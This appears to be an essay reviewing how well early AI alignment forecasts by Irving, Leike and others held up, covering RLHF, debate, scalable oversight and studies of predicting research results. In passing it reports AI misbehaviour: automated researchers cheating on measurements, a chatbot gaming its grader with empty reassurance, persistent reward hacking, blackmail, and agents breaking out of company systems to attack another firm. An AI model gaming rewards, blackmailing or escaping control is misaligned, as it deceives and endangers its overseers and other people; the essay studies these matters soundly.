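Several of these forecasts are known only from recollections. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had promised Dario Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI" in 2018 and had written it in early 2019. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The slides of a talk he gave in April 2019, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), list natural language and reasoning among the abilities OpenAI wanted to improve. This fits his account but doesn't confirm it, because the slides also list robotics and the video game Dota.

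Leike left a better record. In a December 2022 post, he gave five reasons for optimism, and Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces the post's opening. In mid-2023 OpenAI put him and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of its Superalignment project. He then gave long interviews to 80,000 Hours and to Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

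| Date | Forecast or early result | When recorded | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Leike sees a real chance that RLHF won't work any time soon | Recalled in 2023 | It worked in games within the year |
| Summer 2017 | Alec Radford and Paul Christiano try RLHF on language, and it fails | Recalled in 2026 | OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, published in 2022 |
| 2018–2019 | Irving expects language models and reinforcement learning to suffice for AGI | Recalled in 2026 | Right about the direction of research |
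| After 2018 | Irving expects reasoning models earlier than they came | Recalled in 2026 | OpenAI released o1 in 2024 |
| 2018 or 2019 | Amodei expects good behaviour to carry over as models grow; Irving expects an abrupt change past human level | Recalled in 2026 | Undecided |
| 2022 | Leike gives OpenAI's plan about a 60% chance of aligning superintelligence | Reasons at the time, figure in 2023 | Undecided |
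| July 2023 | Leike raises the figure to 85% | At the time | Undecided |
| 2023 | Leike expects scalable oversight to do much of the work of aligning human-level research models | At the time | Not so far |
| 2025 | Leike's internal memo worries about heavier reinforcement learning | Described in 2026 | Tests improved by late 2025; serious incidents followed in 2026 |

### Right about language, wrong about dates

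The failed attempt at RLHF on language came in the summer Irving joined OpenAI, and he gave no details of what went wrong. Christiano was already designing schemes in which language models would reason through a problem in parts, and the group kept working on them. Someone who saw only the failed attempt might have concluded that human feedback suited backflips and video games but not text.

They had worried that explicit reasoning would be too slow and that capable models would work in some other way. AlphaGo encouraged them because it was the strongest Go player in the world and combined quick intuition with a search through possible moves. Irving thought that internet text must contain good and bad ways of reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones and strengthen them. Developers did roughly this several years later.

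Leike wrote in 2022 that a few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would have known little about human values. Irving's forecast contradicted that view, so it deserves more credit than a vague one would, although he says others at OpenAI agreed with him.

He told 80,000 Hours "I was wrong" about the timing of reasoning models. He suspects that the training methods needed tuning, and that models first had to become good enough at correcting their own errors. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is p¹⁰⁰, which is 0.6% when p is 95%, 37% when p is 99% and 90% when p is 99.9%. Its accuracy on each step could improve for years with little effect on long problems before its success rate on them rose very quickly. That makes the timing of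 progress much harder to predict than its direction. Christiano's plans for RLHF and amplification also ran late.

Leike made the opposite mistake about RLHF. He thought it might fail because it combined deep reinforcement learning, which was unreliable at the time, with training one network against the judgments of another. Generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, are also trained that way, and in 2017 they were notoriously hard to train. But RLHF did almost as well on many Atari games as training on the actual score. By 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that it was "so obvious" in hindsight, and he found it strange that anyone had trained language models without human preferences.

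Nobody can yet say who was right about generalisation. Amodei and Irving would both expect fairly good behaviour from models that people can still supervise, so seeing it gives little reason to favour either view. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if Amodei is right) / P(evidence if Irving is right)

Evidence that is about equally likely under both views barely changes the odds between them. Irving says recent models have changed his views much less than they have changed the views of people at the AI companies.

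### Leike's odds

When Leike gave his figure of 85%, Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the plan's chances at 15%. The two numbers are compatible because the market was about success within four years, while Leike was estimating the chance that some version of the plan would ever work. Someone could accept both by believing that, if the plan works at all, it has about an 18% chance (0.15 / 0.85) of working by mid-2027.

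Leike gave dates for the plan on AXRP. He wanted to know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher by mid-2025, to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026, and to have solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027. He left OpenAI in 2024, with most of that time left. In January 2026, at Anthropic, he described the automated researcher as "in sight", and his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. The dates were goals, not predictions, and he had allowed for missing them if models turned out too weak to help. But the models improved quickly, so that reason does not apply.

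His five reasons for optimism have done better than the timetable, though not equally well:

- **Language models already know a lot about what people value.** This has held so far, and has made current models easier to align than agents trained only on games would have been.
- **People only need to align a model that is good enough to do alignment research.** Nobody has yet tested whether this modest goal is enough.
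- **Evaluation is easier than generation.** Leike's example was that choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one. But Elasky and colleagues found that a stronger model's advantage at checking answers did not guarantee that its critiques would help a weaker judge.
- **Researchers can measure progress and improve step by step.** They have done this with visible faults, but Anthropic's automated researchers also found ways to cheat on the measurements.
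- **Language models will become good enough to help with the research.** In 2023 Leike's team had tried GPT-4 and found it "just not very useful". By the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code.

The last of these was a bold forecast, because he made it when the best available model was failing at the job. A sceptical newsletter post from 2023, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the project's share of OpenAI's computing power but said it was unclear how the plan made "the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder". That objection has also held up, since Leike still calls the hard part unsolved.

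In an online discussion in 2023 he said more specifically that he expected scalable oversight to do "a lot of the heavy lifting" by supplying very precise training signals, with help from interpretability, adversarial testing and models' ability to generalise from easy problems to hard ones. *Alignment is not solved* instead gives most of the credit to simple interventions. He had warned in March 2022 that by the time AI contributed much to alignment research, it might already be automating the rest of AI research. That warning now looks accurate, since he wrote in January 2026 that the automation of AI research had begun.

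The 2025 memo is harder to judge because outsiders haven't seen it. Leike decided within about a year that it had aged badly, while companies were still increasing their use of reinforcement learning. A few months later, agents broke out of OpenAI's systems and attacked another company. Depending on what the memo predicted, it may have been more accurate than he thought in January.

### How well can experts pick the better idea?

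Even experts find it hard to predict the results of a single experiment. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They described both methods without the results and asked which had won on more benchmarks. At least one method in every test pair was published after June 2024, when the training data for their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

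Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language-model research, and gave them 45 pairs of ideas. Each prediction took about nine minutes. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, no better than chance. When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the scores were known, the figure rose to 27 pairs, or 60.0%. Ideas that looked mathematically sophisticated often misled the experts.

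Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, about as often as conference reviewers agree on which papers to accept. This is weak evidence that the experts share a view of what makes a good idea, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts' vote but only two more than the best experts. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, it scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without the training scored about 52%. The researchers then tested it on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this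 result is encouraging but weak evidence.

The trained model gives no reasons for its predictions. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning instead of the bare outcomes, accuracy fell to 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports more success with explanations. A small open model trained on public leaderboard results was right about 71% of the time when it explained its choice and 77.1% when it only named a winner. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%.

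Mule and colleagues point out that researchers often work out why a method won only after seeing that it did. They looked for such explanations in papers that had tested both methods in a pair, and ended up with 170 examples for a training set of 10,619 pairs.

These questions were much narrower than whether debate would be useful in 2026. Which of two similar methods works better can depend on details that nobody could guess, while the fate of a research programme may depend on something simpler, such as its cost. So the experts' poor scores don't prove that the agenda's course was unpredictable. But they make it unsurprising that the founders backed some ideas that failed, and give us a reason to distrust anyone who says the successes were obvious in advance.

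### Cheap methods that improve with the model

Someone in 2018 could have used the rule that developers will adopt oversight methods that need little human labour and improve as models do. RLHF fits this rule because a reward model trained on a small number of human judgments can provide feedback for a great deal of training. AI feedback and rubric grading fit even better, since a stronger model can also be a better grader. Paying people to label 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning does not fit, nor does dividing a problem among dozens of volunteers.

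Debate is the main exception to the rule. Models can play every role in it, yet developers haven't adopted it. DeepMind's training experiment is only a few months old, so the rule may still turn out to be right. But debate needed careful adjustment to work, and the step-level rewards that DeepSeek tried were cheap to produce but easy to exploit. Apparently a method also has to be simple to run and hard to game. Companies still pay for human ratings, which is an exception in the other direction.

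Leike told AXRP that developers could train an automated alignment researcher in a safer way that left it less capable, because it "doesn't have to compete in the market". But by early 2026 his colleagues were doing their research with Claude, the same model family that Anthropic sells, apparently because alignment researchers also prefer the most capable assistant they can get.

The founders could have applied this rule themselves, since they already wanted safe training to be competitive.

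### Failures with weak models

The failed attempt of 2017 suggests another rule, that a negative result from a weak model is a poor guide to what stronger models will do. GPT-4's uselessness as a research assistant is a second example. Debate may be a third, since experiments with GPT-4 at New York University in 2023 found no benefit from it, while later experiments with more persuasive debaters found clear benefits. Irving seems to have expected something like this. Filan began AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) by asking what had happened to debate, and the three papers they discussed were all about language models. One used a model to provoke another into bad behaviour, one taught a model to support its answers with quotations, and one measured how uncertain a reward model was.

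The rule does not cover every failure. In the 2022 debates about short stories, people wrote the arguments, so weak models did not cause the negative result. And when a weak model fails by exploiting its reward, a stronger model often does the same. Anthropic's chatbot learned in 2022 to get high scores from its grader by giving empty reassurance, and developers were still trying to stop reward hacking four years later. Better models tend to fix failures caused by a lack of skill, but failures caused by a bad incentive continue until somebody changes the incentive.

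Successes with weak models can mislead too, as Anthropic found when it tried one of its automated researchers' methods on Claude Sonnet 4. Prover–estimator debate failed in a very small model, but a test at that scale, whatever its result, is weak evidence of how the method would do in stronger models.

This rule is also easy to overrate, because people discuss RLHF on language, which eventually worked, far more than the many ideas that failed on small models and would have failed on large ones.

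### Obstacles found by argument or by watching people

A third rule is that obstacles found by reasoning or in small studies with people tend to last. Obfuscated arguments are the strongest evidence for it. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, and nobody has a good solution yet. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had recommended studies with people in 2019, partly because some problems might appear only in realistic discussions. This was good advice, because experiments with models could easily have missed the problem. Models still can't keep up a debate for hours and make hundreds of points, as people can.

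Leike and colleagues' 2018 warning about incomplete checklists has lasted as well, since models trained on rubrics in 2026 ran into exactly that problem.

Other obstacles did not last. Leike's comparison of RLHF with image generators was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. Some theorists considered an AI's reasoning about itself a deep and confusing problem. One participant in an online discussion pointed out that people with this view would have expected trouble for Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own answers. The method nevertheless worked fairly well. Debates about short stories produced negative results at first and positive ones a year later, though under different conditions.

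The obstacles that lasted follow from the structure of the method. If an honest debater can't find the flaw in an argument, using a different network doesn't help. But the comparison with image generators depended on the training techniques of 2017, which soon improved. Someone in 2018 could have told these two kinds of obstacle apart, though not always with confidence. For example, the objection that small pieces of work lose their context looked structural, but much of its practical force disappeared when models became able to read whole books.

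An obstacle can also last because nobody can test it. Obfuscated arguments are still an open problem after six years, which shows that they are hard to prevent but not that they will often matter.

### Proposals taken apart

Developers have mostly adopted only parts of oversight proposals. They use the checklists from recursive reward modelling, but without having a person weigh the results every time. They also use the teamwork from amplification, but usually leave out the training that was meant to follow it.

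RLHF is an important counterexample, because InstructGPT used the 2017 method almost unchanged. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment in its products as a complete procedure. In both cases, people at OpenAI had designed the method or brought it with them, and had tested it on models much like the ones they meant to release.

The rule is too easy to satisfy, because any proposal with five ingredients will share one or two with whatever comes later. A sharper version is that developers keep the parts that raise a model's performance and drop the parts meant only to provide assurance. Amplification fits this version well, since developers kept the idea of training on the output of a slower system and mostly dropped the inductive safety argument. Anthropic's use of older models to inspect the training of newer ones does not fit, because its main purpose is assurance. It may have survived because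 it runs alongside the training without slowing it much.

### Few cases and known outcomes

All four rules rest on about half a dozen methods, and the cases aren't independent. The same small group of people proposed most of them, often while working at the same company. With so few cases, it is easy to find a rule that fits. Suppose a rule has no predictive value and gives a yes or no for each of five methods. It has a 1 in 32 chance of being right about all five. Someone who tries 20 such rules has a chance of

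1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47%

of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The rules above don't even fit perfectly, and their refinements, such as the distinction between lack of skill and bad incentives, came after the exceptions were known. A fair test would apply them to methods whose fate is still open. Wen and colleagues' system can't settle the matter either, since a model that has read about ChatGPT can't make an honest forecast from the standpoint of 2018.

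Much of the evidence is also missing. Irving described the failed 2017 experiment in an interview nine years later. Leike told AXRP about a preliminary test in which people who couldn't program tried to find faults in code with an AI's help, and "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". That result bears directly on whether non-experts can supervise expert work, but he gave no figures. Companies have less reason to publish failures than successes, and they keep some successes private because of their commercial value.

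The scores also depend on what counts as success. The founders' 2018 standard required a method to keep working for broadly superhuman systems, and no oversight method has met it yet. Leike's definition on AXRP was much looser and included any set of techniques that uses AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. His forecast that scalable oversight would play a major part in alignment looks wrong if it refers to debate or recursive reward modelling. It looks better if AI feedback counts, because one of the "simple interventions" he credits with stopping blackmail was to train reward models on synthetic data.
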